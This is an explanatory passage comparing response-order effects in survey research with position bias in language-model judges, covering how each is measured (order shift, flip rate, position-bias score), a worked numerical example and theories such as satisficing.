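# Order effects in survey respondents and in language model judges

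## What order effects are and how they are measured

A response-order effect is a change in people's answers to a question caused only by the order of the answer options. Survey researchers have recorded such effects since the 1940s. Language models that pick the better of two texts show a similar effect. For some pairs, swapping the order of the texts changes which one the model picks. This similarity raises the questions of whether people and models do this for the same reasons and whether pollsters' precautions also work on models.

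A well-known survey example concerns what Americans want in a child. In 1984 interviewers for the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, showed people a card with 13 qualities and asked for the three most desirable. Two-thirds of the respondents saw a card with "has good manners" at the top and "is a good student" at the bottom. The rest saw the same list in reverse. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, compared the two groups. Good manners made the top three for 26.4% of the people who saw it first and for 10.1% of those who saw it last. Being considerate of others stood eleventh on the standard card and third on the reversed one, and its share went from 24.9% to 39.5%. So on one card manners came out slightly ahead of consideration, and on the other consideration won by almost four to one.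 (The split between the groups was not purely random: people with the standard card had more education. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was.)

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give the corresponding example for a language model in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They asked GPT-4 to compare two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B. Their prompt told GPT-4 to judge impartially, consider factors such as accuracy and depth, give a short explanation, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. It also told GPT-4 to avoid position biases. GPT-4 still picked whichever answer came first, and in both orders it gave the same reason, that the answer was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics.

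Order effects also occur in models newer than GPT-4. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, a model from March 2026, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped.

### Primacy, recency and the order of questions

A primacy effect occurs when people choose an option more often because it comes first or early, as with the card of children's qualities. A recency effect occurs when they choose it more often because it comes last or late. These definitions have hardly changed in decades. *Response order effects in the Youth Tobacco Survey* (Batra, Gray and colleagues, 2014) takes its definitions from Krosnick and Alwin. With only two options, favouring the first and avoiding the last produce the same choices, so no experiment on that question alone can distinguish them. In a longer list, both effects can occur at once, so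 that people choose the middle options less often.

The order of questions can also affect answers, even when the order of options stays the same. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a December 2008 poll in which 88% of respondents said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when the question came immediately after one about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when it did not. The earlier question provided context for the later one, while the options stayed the same. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) treats question order and option order as separate problems, and the usual precautions differ too. The National Academies' *When I'm 64* (2006) explains that researchers often put unrelated "buffer" items between two related questions so that the earlier one is less present in memory. These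 items do not change which option is listed first. Everything below concerns the order of options.

### What model judges do, and why their order effects matter

A model judge is a language model used to evaluate texts, most often by choosing the better of two answers to a question. Model judges are attractive because they can produce thousands of verdicts quickly and cheaply, whereas Zheng and colleagues needed 58 people, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on chatbot answers. Counting only votes that named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

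The 85% figure, however, excludes ties. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 about each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie, so the figure leaves out the pairs on which order decided the verdict. With ties and conflicting verdicts included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time on the first round of questions, and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random verdicts would give 33% by this measure. GPT-4 still did well compared with people, but a high agreement figure can leave out order effects.

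Developers use such verdicts to rank models on leaderboards and to check products before and after release. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) refers to hundreds of documented industrial deployments. Developers also use the verdicts in training. They can train a reward model to predict which answer a judge would prefer, then train a chatbot to score well with it. In a simpler method, best-of-N selection, a system writes several answers and keeps the one the judge ranks highest.

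Position bias is a model judge's tendency to favour whichever answer appears in a given position in the prompt. If a judge favours the first answer and one model's answers always come first, that model gains leaderboard wins because of its position. Shuffling the order removes this advantage on average, but it doesn't correct the individual verdicts, which training and best-of-N selection depend on. A training label that would flip if the answers were swapped carries little information about which answer was better.

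*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines a related order effect, in which judges score answers against a written rubric and the order of the criteria varies. The researchers ranked the candidate answers to each prompt under a fixed order and under a balanced mixture of orders. The top-ranked answer differed in 21–38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least bias overall. Their explanation is that a ranking depends on how much the scores of individual items move, and large movements in both directions can average out to a small bias.

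### Three measures

Survey researchers usually measure an order effect as a difference between two percentages. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (2007), Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues analysed 548 telephone experiments by the Gallup Organization. In each, a random half of the respondents heard two options in one order and the other half heard them in reverse. The order shift, d, is the percentage choosing an option when it is last minus the percentage choosing it when it is first. It runs from −100 to +100, where a positive d means recency, a negative d means primacy, and zero means that order made no difference on balance.

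When a question has two options, the shift is the same whichever option is used to measure it. If a share *a* of people choose X when it comes first and a share *b* choose it when it comes last, the shift for X is *b* − *a*, or 100 × (*b* − *a*) in percentage points. Y is last whenever X is first, so Y's share is 1 − *a* when last and 1 − *b* when first, and the difference is again *b* − *a*. In longer lists, each option has its own shift. On the 1984 cards, the shift was −16.3 percentage points for good manners and −9.9 for being a good student, although the two only traded places at the ends of the list.

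Researchers who study model judges mostly report two other numbers, both from a swap test, in which the judge gets the same pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses a different answer the second time. A judge that replies "A" both times has flipped, because "A" labels a different answer in each order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that on a flipped pair the judge has chosen each answer once, so if one answer is correct, the judge was right in one order and wrong in the other. A flip therefore shows that the judge is unreliable on that pair, but it doesn't show that either order is worse to use.

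Norman and colleagues use a position-bias score, which is the absolute difference between 0.5 and the share of wins that go to the answer shown first, counted over both orders. It ranges from 0 for a judge with no position preference to 0.5 for a judge that always picks the answer in the same position.

The score and d are the same measurement on different scales, provided there are two options and no ties. When X is first, the first-shown answer wins with share *a*. When Y is first, it wins with share 1 − *b*. The two orders occur equally often, so the overall share of first-place wins is

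P = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2 = 1/2 − (*b* − *a*) / 2.

P then differs from one half by half the difference between *a* and *b*. With d in percentage points, the score is the absolute value of d divided by 200, so a survey experiment with a d of 10 points in either direction corresponds to a judge with a score of 0.05. Because the score drops the sign, it doesn't show whether the judge leans towards the first answer or the second.

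### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares answers from two models, X and Y, on 1,000 questions, sees every pair in both orders and never declares a tie.

| Kind of pair | Number | Winner when X is first | Winner when Y is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X wins in both orders | 480 | X | X |
| Y wins in both orders | 320 | Y | Y |
| The first-shown answer wins | 150 | X | Y |
| The second-shown answer wins | 50 | Y | X |

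When X comes first, it wins 480 + 150 = 630 pairs, or 63%. When it comes second, it wins 480 + 50 = 530, or 53%. So d is 53 − 63 = −10 points, a primacy effect. The first-shown answer wins 630 times in one order and 320 + 150 = 470 times in the other. That is 1,100 wins out of 2,000, or 55%, so the position-bias score is 0.05. The judge changes its verdict on 150 + 50 = 200 pairs, a flip rate of 20%.

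The flip rate is the sum of the two kinds of flip, and d is the difference between them, so the size of d cannot exceed the flip rate and equals it only if every flip goes the same way. If the 200 flips had split into 100 and 100, d and the score would both be zero, but the flip rate would still be 20%.

Real judges differ a good deal in how much their flips in opposite directions cancel out. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts flips by direction for three judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the first-shown text in both orders 38 times and the second-shown text 68 times, so its 106 flips leave a net lean of 30 toward the second. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the first-shown text in both orders once and the second-shown text 794 times, so its net lean of 793 is nearly equal to its 795 flips.

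Ties can make an unbiased judge appear biased. If a judge with no position bias declares a tie on 10% of pairs, the first-shown and second-shown answers each win 45% of the time, and the score formula, applied literally, gives 0.05. Holbrook and colleagues avoided a similar problem in surveys by excluding respondents who said "don't know" or refused to answer, so their two percentages always added up to 100. Published scores for judges need care for this reason. On MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, Norman and colleagues report a score of 0.057 for Llama 3.3 70B, which would make d about 11 points, and a flip rate of 7.7%. Without ties, that combination is impossible. MT-Bench allows ties, and the two numbers come from separate test protocols; either could explain the mismatch.

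### One answer per person, two verdicts per pair

The survey counterpart of the swap test is the split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns people to groups that get different versions of one question. Each person answers once. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' answers beyond sampling error must come from the version.

Suppose 1,000 people have the same tendencies as the 1,000 pairs in the table: 480 would choose X in either order, 320 would choose Y in either order, 150 would choose whichever came first and 50 whichever came last. A split ballot would find about 63% for X in the half that saw X first and about 53% in the other half, a net shift of 10 points. It would not reveal that 200 people's answers depend on the order, because each person sees only one version. The same two percentages would fit a population in which 10% of people respond to order,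 all favouring the first option, or one in which 84% do, with 47% choosing the first option and 37% the last. An order shift near zero in a survey is therefore weak evidence that order didn't affect individuals' answers.

Asking the same person a question twice, with the options reversed the second time, is a poor way to measure order effects. Someone who has just chosen between unemployment and crime as the country's more important problem will remember the choice and may repeat it to be consistent. A language model can be tested in both orders without this problem, because it has no record of the first order if the second is given in a fresh prompt.

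The swap test is also more precise, because it compares each pair with itself. With the numbers above, 2,000 verdicts on 1,000 pairs give a standard error of about 1.4 points for d, while a split ballot of 2,000 people would give about 2.2 points. Gallup's experiments had 853 respondents on average, so the standard error is near 3.4 points, and a shift of 5 points is hard to tell from chance in any one experiment. This is a good reason to pool several hundred experiments, as Holbrook and colleagues did.

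*LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how well judges predict people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, reports two measures of order effects. Its "swap error" is the percentage of predictions that fail to follow the answers when the answers swap places, and its "order term" estimates whether a judge still leans towards one version. Most of the judges leaned towards the second version, Version B.

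The flip rate also picks up randomness. Developers can set a model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its output, and at high settings a judge may change its verdict on a second run even if nothing is swapped. A judge that ignores position and tosses a fair coin on 400 close pairs out of 1,000 will flip on about 200 of them, 100 in each direction, which gives a flip rate of 20% with no position bias. To separate position bias from randomness, a researcher has to repeat the same order as well as swap it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses "flip rate" for a different quantity, the instability of verdicts over repeated trials of a pair.

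Repeating a comparison without swapping the order of the answers can hide an order effect. A judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict on every run, but its verdict on every pair will flip when the answers are swapped. Norman and colleagues found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B. Its verdicts were almost perfectly stable across repeated runs (a reliability of 0.992 out of 1), but it had the worst position-bias score of the 21 judges they tested.

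Survey researchers can detect some of the order effects that a split ballot misses by computing d separately for different groups. If younger respondents leaned towards the first option and older ones towards the last, the two shifts would cancel in the total but appear in the breakdown by age. Opposite shifts within a group would still cancel, so researchers need some idea of who is most sensitive to order when they choose the groups. Holbrook and colleagues divided their respondents by schooling and by age because satisficing, the theory they were testing, predicts larger effects among people who find a question harder to think through.

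## Theories of why order changes people's answers

The economist Herbert Simon proposed the idea behind satisficing in the 1950s to correct how economists described choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he pointed out that the standard theory required people to put a value on every possible outcome and rank them all consistently. He knew of no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complex.

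Simon suggested that people often use a threshold instead. Someone selling a house might treat any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory and any offer below it as unsatisfactory. One objection is that a sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of Simon's replies was that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before the next one comes. The order of the offers then matters, because if the $16,000 offer comes first, the seller takes it and never hears the $25,000 one.

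Krosnick and Alwin applied to response order Simon's idea that people often settle for the first acceptable option instead of searching for the best. A survey respondent with a card can read all the options in a few seconds, so stopping early saves little effort. But Krosnick and Alwin noted that respondents also lose almost nothing by giving an answer that is merely acceptable. They expected people to take the first acceptable option most often when the list is long and several options seem about equally suitable.

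Suitability matters because stopping early changes a respondent's answer only if they find both options acceptable. Suppose 30% of respondents stop at the first acceptable option, and half of them find both X and Y acceptable. That half, 15% of the sample, chooses X when X comes first and Y when Y comes first. Everyone else answers the same way in both orders, so the order shift d is −15 points. If nobody found both options acceptable, d would be zero, however many people stopped early.

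### Thorough and less thorough answers

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering a question into four stages. A respondent asked whether unemployment or inflation is the more important problem facing the country first interprets the question, deciding for instance what "important" means. The respondent next retrieves relevant memories, such as supermarket prices, a neighbour who lost a job, or something from the news. The respondent then integrates these memories into a single judgment and reports it by choosing an option. Retrieval works like drawing a sample from memory, and the sample contains too much of whatever comes to mind easily.

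*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) defines optimizing as carrying out all four stages thoroughly. In weak satisficing, a person goes through the same stages with less care, searching memory briefly and choosing an option without much precision. In strong satisficing, the person skips retrieval and integration and looks for an answer that will seem reasonable to the interviewer. They might agree with whatever the question asserts, endorse the status quo, say "don't know" or pick at random. Krosnick had already made this distinction in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991).

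Krosnick attributes order effects to weak satisficing rather than the stronger form, in which people pick at random. People who pick at random choose the first option no more often than the last, so they add noise to a survey but leave d at zero. d moves only if people think about the options, but about some more than others.

Respondents are more likely to satisfice when a question is harder and when they are less motivated or less able to answer it. Obscure wording, facts that are hard to recall, distractions and an interviewer who reads fast all make a question harder. Motivation depends on whether the topic matters to the respondent, whether the survey seems useful, how the interviewer behaves and how tired the respondent is. Ability covers skill at complex thinking, but also practice in thinking about the topic and having an opinion ready. A well-educated person can therefore have little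 ability to answer a question about an obscure bill.

Tourangeau and Rasinski argue that people who know and care little about an issue may construct an opinion from superficial cues in the situation. In one experiment, they asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% of respondents favoured the bill. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% did, apparently because they took it for an anti-inflation measure. In a further experiment on another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the question explained the issue.

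That experiment changed the order of questions, which is only loosely similar to changing the order of options. Questions about inflation give an uninformed person a hint, right or wrong, about what the bill does, while an option's place on a list gives no such hint. Lack of information may leave people open to outside influences, but it doesn't explain why an option's position influences them or which position gets chosen more often.

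### Why cards favour early options and speech favours late ones

Satisficing theory explains order effects with two assumptions. People give some options more thought than others, and when they think about an option, they tend to look for reasons to choose it, which psychologists call confirmatory bias. Because questionnaire writers usually offer only reasonable options, people who look for a reason to choose one nearly always find it.

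When the options are on a card, respondents start at the top and find a reason or two in favour of the first option. By the time they reach the later options, thoughts about the earlier ones interfere and fatigue may have set in. A weak satisficer can then skim the rest or stop at an option that seems good enough. Either way, the early options are chosen more often, so the theory predicts a primacy effect.

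When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thought about the one before it. The respondent has time to think only when the interviewer pauses after the last option, which is then the freshest in memory. The same search for favourable reasons now helps that option, so the theory predicts a recency effect. Krosnick allows that some people may hear out a short list, go back in memory to the first option and work forward, which would produce a primacy effect. This takes more effort than starting with the last option, so weak satisficers should seldom do it.

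The prediction for spoken options also depends on when the respondent starts to form a judgment. Holbrook and colleagues distinguish three kinds of wording. When a question begins "Which of the following", people know to wait for the whole list, so recency should follow. The wording "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" sounds complete after its first sentence. Some respondents will have formed an opinion by then, and may listen only until they hear an option that matches it. That should weaken recency and could produce primacy. The third wording, "Do you think that President Bill Clinton is trustworthy or dangerous?", can sound like a yes/no question until the word "or", so people might be tempted to agree with the first description.

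Rating scales, such as one running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", need a separate explanation. Krosnick suggests that many people's attitudes cover a range of such a scale, so several neighbouring answers are acceptable to them. Someone who considers the answers in order and takes the first acceptable one will favour the early end of the scale. Krosnick expects primacy for spoken scales as well as written ones, because people can probably judge each answer as they hear it.

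### Memory and comparison

A simpler explanation is that people forget some of the options. In memory experiments, the first items on a list are the most likely to enter long-term memory, while the last items are still in short-term memory when the list ends. People who recall the list immediately remember the last items best, while those who recall it after a delay remember the early items better. Both groups remember the middle items worst. Since respondents can't choose an option they have forgotten, this would favour both ends of a long spoken list, especially the last options, because survey respondents answer immediately.

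Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, doubt that forgetting is the main cause. Order effects occur even in questions with only two or three options, which almost anyone can remember for a few seconds. Long lists have mostly produced primacy effects, although people who answer without delay should remember the last items best. Those lists are also usually shown on cards, so respondents don't have to remember them. Krosnick and Alwin also thought memory was irrelevant when lists were short or shown on cards. That leaves forgetting as a contributing cause only when an interviewer reads out a long or complicated list.

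Krosnick and Alwin also suggested that early options may set the standard by which people understand and judge later ones. On the card of children's qualities, someone who reads "has good manners" first may think about how children behave towards other people, and read the rest of the list with that in mind. This would give early options an advantage even when respondents consider every item carefully.

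Order can also affect answers through contrast, when people judge an item against the ones before it. Schwarz and Hippler describe a German survey in which people picked typically German foods from a list. More of them picked noodles and potatoes when rice came earlier in the list. In a later experiment, people rated drinks as more typically German when vodka came first than when beer did. Asking them first to estimate how many Germans drink vodka or beer had the same effect, but asking about the calories in those drinks did not, so the comparison has to involve the quality being judged. Contrast occurs even when people rate every item separately and give each about the same attention, so it doesn't depend on laziness.

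Contrast can look like primacy or recency, depending on which option stands out. If people are choosing whom they like from a list of names, a very popular person in the middle makes the moderately popular people further down seem less appealing, so early names seem to have an advantage. A very unpopular person in the middle has the opposite effect. With only two options, though, contrast shouldn't change which one wins. It makes the second option look worse if the first is better, and better if the first is worse, so it only widens the existing gap.

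### When more thought hurts an option

*A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) shares one assumption with satisficing theory, which is that an option's position affects how much thought it gets. The paper treats each option as a short persuasive argument. Agreeing thoughts make a person more likely to choose the option, and disagreeing thoughts make them less likely to. Extra thought therefore helps a plausible option but hurts an implausible one, because the person finds more wrong with it.

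Suppose a respondent reading two options from a card has five thoughts about the first and two about the second. If both options are plausible and every thought counts as +1, the first wins with 5 against 2. If both are implausible and every thought counts as −1, the second wins with −2 against −5. If the options were read aloud instead, the second would get the five thoughts, and both results would reverse.

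Respondents differ in what they find plausible. Putting a liberal statement at the top of a card should raise support for it among liberals and lower it among conservatives, and these shifts may cancel out in the total. Schwarz and Hippler report some preliminary evidence for this from German polls, using respondents' attitudes as a rough guide to what they would find plausible.

Krosnick's account and that of Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann predict the same order effects in most surveys, because researchers avoid options that many people would find absurd. When an option is weak, Krosnick's account implies that people with a strong enough confirmatory bias would still find reasons to favour it, while the other implies that closer attention should expose its flaws. Krosnick later accepted that plausibility also matters, because even a person looking for reasons to favour a highly implausible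 option may find none. This makes his theory more realistic but harder to refute, because thinking longer about an option can now make people more or less likely to choose it. In a fair test, researchers have to decide which options are plausible before they look at the order effect.

### What the theories predict for a model judge

Both answers in a prompt stay available until the judge gives its verdict, as they would on a card. But when most current language models process a word, they can draw only on the words before it, so the judge can use the first answer when processing the second but not the reverse.

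Keeping the options available doesn't guarantee primacy in people either. *The impact of administration mode on response effects in survey measurement* (Schwarz, Strack and colleagues, 1990) discusses experiments in which interviewers read the options aloud and then showed them on a card. Most of these experiments tended towards recency, as if people had thought about the options while listening and paid little attention to the card. It is similarly unclear whether a model judge weighs the answers while processing them or while writing an explanation afterwards.

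Fatigue and boredom have no obvious counterpart in a model. A model doesn't rush through the end of a prompt to finish sooner, and if each comparison comes in a fresh prompt, earlier comparisons can't tire it. Some parts of satisficing theory rest on saving effort, including the tendency to stop at the first acceptable option, the skimming of later options and the condition of motivation. Applying these parts to models requires a substitute for effort. The most practical candidate is the amount of reasoning a model writes before its verdict, because developers can vary it.

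Difficulty and ability seem easier to apply to language model judges. A pair is difficult when the answers are close in quality, and some models are more capable than others. But in satisficing theory, difficulty and low ability matter because they make careful thought take more effort. If careful thought takes no extra effort for a model, a hard comparison or a weak model is a reason to expect more mistakes, but not to expect them to favour one position.

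The other mechanisms do not depend on saving effort. A model might generate reasons in favour of an answer, use the first answer as a standard for judging the next, or fail to use part of a long prompt, however much reasoning it writes. The plausibility account requires one answer to get more consideration than the other, but this could happen for any reason.

One result would not help to choose between the theories. Let *g* be how much better a judge finds X than Y when position is left out, and let *b* be the bonus that an answer gets for coming first. X wins in first place if *g* + *b* is above zero, and in second place if *g* − *b* is above zero. The verdict flips only when *g* lies between −*b* and *b*, which means that the two answers are close. A bonus for coming second gives the same result. Any steady preference for a position will therefore produce flips mainly on close pairs, whether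 or not the judge is satisficing. More specific predictions are needed:

- A judge that stops at the first acceptable answer should favour the first-shown answer, but only when both answers are acceptable. The effect should shrink when the model reasons at greater length before its verdict.
- A judge that gives one answer more thought, and looks mainly for reasons to choose it, should favour that answer. This will be the first answer if the prompt works like a card and the second if it works like speech. The direction alone is therefore a weak test, but the judge's written explanation might also give the favoured answer more, and more favourable, discussion.
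- If extra thought helps good answers and hurts bad ones, the judge should favour one position when both answers are good and the opposite position when both are bad.
- If the cause is a limit on memory, order should matter little for two short answers and more as the answers get longer. In a long list, the options in the middle should do worst.
- If the first answer sets the standard, the judge should favour it even after long reasoning, and the points on which it compares the two answers should change when they swap places.
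- Contrast alone should leave the winner of a pair unchanged. In a list of three or more, placing a very poor answer in the middle should help the answers that come after it.

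## Experiments on survey respondents

Satisficing theory predicts that respondents will favor the first options on a printed card and the last options read aloud. Krosnick and Alwin tested this with a 1984 survey card listing children's qualities, and Holbrook and colleagues tested it with Gallup telephone polls from 1995 to 2000. Both studies found order effects in the predicted direction. The largest shift on the card was about 17 percentage points, while the average shift in the telephone polls was about 2.

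### Thirteen qualities on a card

The General Social Survey interviewed 1,473 people in 1984. Each respondent named the three most desirable qualities, then the best of those three, then the three least important qualities and the least important of all. Krosnick and Alwin excluded the 8.3% who gave incomplete answers, leaving 905 people with the standard card and 446 with the reversed one. The excluded people had less education and smaller vocabularies than the rest, so the analysis lost some of the respondents whom the theory expects to be most sensitive to order.

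| Quality | Place on standard card | Place on reversed card | In top three, standard card | In top three, reversed card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 12 | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Is honest | 3 | 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Is neat and clean | 4 | 10 | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5 | 9 | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Has self-control | 6 | 8 | 11.5% | 13.7% |
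| Acts like a boy, or like a girl | 7 | 7 | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Gets along well with other children | 8 | 6 | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Obeys parents well | 9 | 5 | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Is responsible | 10 | 4 | 34.1% | 33.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 3 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is interested in how and why things happen | 12 | 2 | 17.9% | 24.9% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 1 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Respondents chose the three qualities at each end of the card more often when those qualities were near the top. The effect was largest for honesty, at 17.3 points. Honesty was the most popular quality in both orders, but its lead over good judgment shrank from 27 points when it was near the top to less than 8 when it was near the bottom.

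In the middle of the card, "is neat and clean" and "is responsible" each moved six places, but their shares changed by less than one point. The advantage therefore seems limited to the first few places rather than declining steadily down the card. Respondents could produce roughly this pattern by taking the first three acceptable qualities, or by reading the whole card but thinking hardest about the first few lines.

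Obedience is an odd case because it gained 6 points although it moved only from ninth place to fifth. The flawed random assignment may explain this, since the better-educated group got the standard card. In these data, people with more education tended to value self-direction (good judgment, curiosity) over conformity (obedience, good manners). More of the people inclined to choose obedience therefore had the reversed card, which would raise obedience's share on that card regardless of its position.

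The imbalance in education should have reduced the shift for good manners, because better-educated respondents should choose manners less often. Yet the better-educated group, which saw manners first, chose it far more often. The same reasoning applies to being considerate, which that group saw near the bottom of the list. Honesty is almost unrelated to the contrast between conformity and self-direction, so the imbalance should hardly affect it. The flaw in the assignment therefore doesn't explain the three largest shifts, though it may explain the one for obedience.

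Order made almost no difference to the "least important" choices. The only significant change was for good manners, which 20.7% of respondents chose when it came first and 25.8% when it came last. This difference seems to come from the earlier question, because people who had just called manners desirable would not then call it unimportant. Among those who had not chosen it as desirable, about 28% called it least important on one card and about 29% on the other.

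Krosnick and Alwin suggest that by this stage respondents knew the list better and had three fewer qualities to choose from. The second choice may also have been easier because three-quarters of respondents in both groups put "acts like a boy" or "acts like a girl" among the least important, so many had one of their three answers ready. Whatever the explanation, the result shows that a long list on a card doesn't produce a primacy effect by itself.

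Order may also have affected a relationship that sociologists study with this question. Richer people valued conformity less on both cards, but the correlation was −0.27 on the standard card and −0.46 on the reversed one. The difference falls just short of the usual 5% significance level. If it is real, a researcher could reach different conclusions about social class and parents' values depending on which card the interviewers used.

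### Were less educated people more sensitive to the card?

Krosnick and Alwin compared people who had at most a high school education and scored 0 to 6 on a ten-word vocabulary test with people who had some college education and scored 7 to 10. Order significantly changed the shares of all six qualities at the ends of the card in the less educated group, but the share of only one in the other group.

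That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the groups were not the same size and a small sample can miss a shift that a large one would detect. Testing directly whether the shift differs between the groups (an interaction) is better. Four of the 13 qualities showed an interaction at the 5% level, all narrowly: good judgment, obedience, being considerate and being a good student. Trying hard to succeed showed one only at the 10% level. Krosnick and Alwin dismiss the result for good judgment because neither group showed an order effect on it.

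Chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one such result in 13 tests, and there were four. But the tests aren't independent, because each person could choose only three qualities, so a gain for one meant a loss for another. The shifts for honesty and good manners were among the largest, but they didn't differ significantly between the groups. The experiment is strong evidence of a primacy effect on a long card, but much weaker evidence about which respondents produce it.

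### Two options over the telephone

Holbrook and colleagues had far more data on that second question, with 548 experiments from 149 surveys. More than a quarter of the questions were about presidential candidates and elections, and another 18% were about the scandals surrounding President Clinton.

The average order shift d was 2.19 points towards the option read last. On the scale for model judges, that would be a position-bias score of about 0.011. Recency was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments and primacy in 1.8%. Another 42.7% leaned towards recency and 35.2% towards primacy, but by amounts that chance could explain.

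Even if order never mattered, about 2.5% of experiments would show significant primacy by chance under the usual two-tailed test. The ten or so primacy results are therefore no evidence of a real primacy effect on any of those questions. The recency results are too numerous to be due to chance, and they also suggest that the shift varied from question to question. If every question had a true shift of 2.19 points, an experiment with the average number of respondents would find significant recency about 9% of the time, or 16% with the more lenient one-tailed tests that Holbrook and colleagues mostly used.

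To see which questions had larger shifts, the researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 1, based on the number of sentences, words per sentence and letters per word. The recency effect was about 1.8 points larger for each 0.1 increase in difficulty. It was 1.9 points larger when the options were full sentences than when they were single words. There was weaker evidence that the effect was larger when the two options were separate ideas, such as "trustworthy or dangerous", than when one negated the other.

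The difficulty of the wording mattered mainly for people without a college education:

| Respondents' schooling | Average order shift (d) | Added recency for each 0.1 of question difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 2.89 | 2.8 |
| Finished high school, with or without vocational training | 2.62 | 2.1 |
| At least some college | 0.57 | 0.1 |

The first two groups did not differ significantly from each other, but both differed clearly from the third. Holbrook and colleagues had expected a slightly different pattern. In older experiments, Narayan and Krosnick had found large order effects only among people who had not finished high school, while high school graduates resembled people who had been to college.

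The right-hand column supports satisficing theory more directly than the averages do. The theory implies that a hard question should worsen answers most among the people least able to cope with it, and Holbrook and colleagues were the first to find this pattern for order effects. A general habit of favouring the last thing heard would not explain why long words and sentences changed the order effect so little among people with some college education.

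Recency also varied with the form of the question, and was strongest in "Which of the following" questions. It was 1.5 points weaker in questions whose first sentence sounded complete, a difference that grew to 4.5 points among people who had not finished high school. Questions that at first sounded like yes/no questions fell in between, and did not differ significantly from "Which of the following" questions.

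Holbrook and colleagues measured the pauses in recordings of 71 interviews to find out whether interviewers gave people time to form an answer after that first sentence. The average pause was 0.38 seconds after the opening sentence of one such question, and 0.32 seconds before the "or" in a yes/no question. This is weak support, because the difference of 0.06 seconds was only marginally significant and comes from one question of each type.

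Recency also increased by about 0.03 points for each question people had already answered, or 1.5 points for fifty questions. The increase seems to begin only after many questions, since the 285 experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions showed no significant relationship. Fatigue is a natural explanation for this pattern.

All these comparisons between questions are weaker evidence than the order shifts themselves, because Gallup randomised the order of the options but not which questions were long, had full sentences as options or came late in the interview. For example, difficult questions may have been about unfamiliar subjects, and the subject might have caused some of the extra recency.

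### Age

Bärbel Knäuper reported in 1999 that older people are much more sensitive to the order of spoken options. She reanalysed 14 survey experiments from the 1970s and 1980 and found an average recency effect of 31 points among people aged 65 and over, compared with 14 among younger people. In *The Perils of Interpreting Age Differences in Attitude Reports* (2007), Knäuper, Schwarz and colleagues attribute the gap to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Working memory declines with age, so older people may forget the first option while they think about their answer.

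Holbrook and colleagues found no such gap. In their data, the average shift was 2.07 points for people aged 65 and over and 2.21 points for younger people. They suggest that Knäuper's result was due to education rather than age. Older Americans in the 1970s had much less schooling than younger ones, and that difference later narrowed. In one long-running series of election surveys, the correlation between age and education went from −0.20 in 1968 to 0.05 in 2002. Knäuper had analysed people with more and less education separately, but Holbrook and colleagues reply that schooling still varied within each of her groups.

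This explanation has two problems. In the General Social Survey, the correlation between age and education changed much less, from −0.19 in 1972 to −0.13 in 2002. The explanation also doesn't account for why the younger people in Knäuper's data had an average shift of 14 points, more than six times the figure for younger people in the Gallup polls. The two sets of experiments must differ in some other way, and the choice of questions is an obvious possible difference.

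Holbrook and colleagues found that difficult wording increased recency more than twice as much among older people as among younger ones, which might help to reconcile the two studies. If the earlier experiments used harder questions than Gallup's, older people's answers could have shifted much more than younger people's in those experiments but barely more on Gallup's questions.

Knäuper and colleagues tested the memory explanation in a laboratory, with 165 people aged 60 or over and 82 younger adults with similar schooling. They varied the order of questions instead of the order of options. An earlier question changed the answers of older people with good working memory. It didn't change the answers of older people with poor working memory, presumably because they no longer had the earlier question in mind. This makes it plausible that memory is what changes with age. But the participants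 could see all the options on a screen, so the experiment doesn't show that people forget the first of two spoken options.

Evidence from young respondents fits an explanation based on cognitive ability. *Children and Adolescents as Respondents* reports that response-order effects became smaller with age. With some exceptions, they were also larger among pupils who did less well at school.

### General ability or knowledge of the issue?

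Education is a rough measure, because people with more schooling tend to find reading and abstract reasoning easier and to know more about politics. McKee McClendon argued in *Acquiescence and Recency Response-Order Effects in Interview Surveys* (1991) that lack of knowledge about the particular issue matters more than low general ability.

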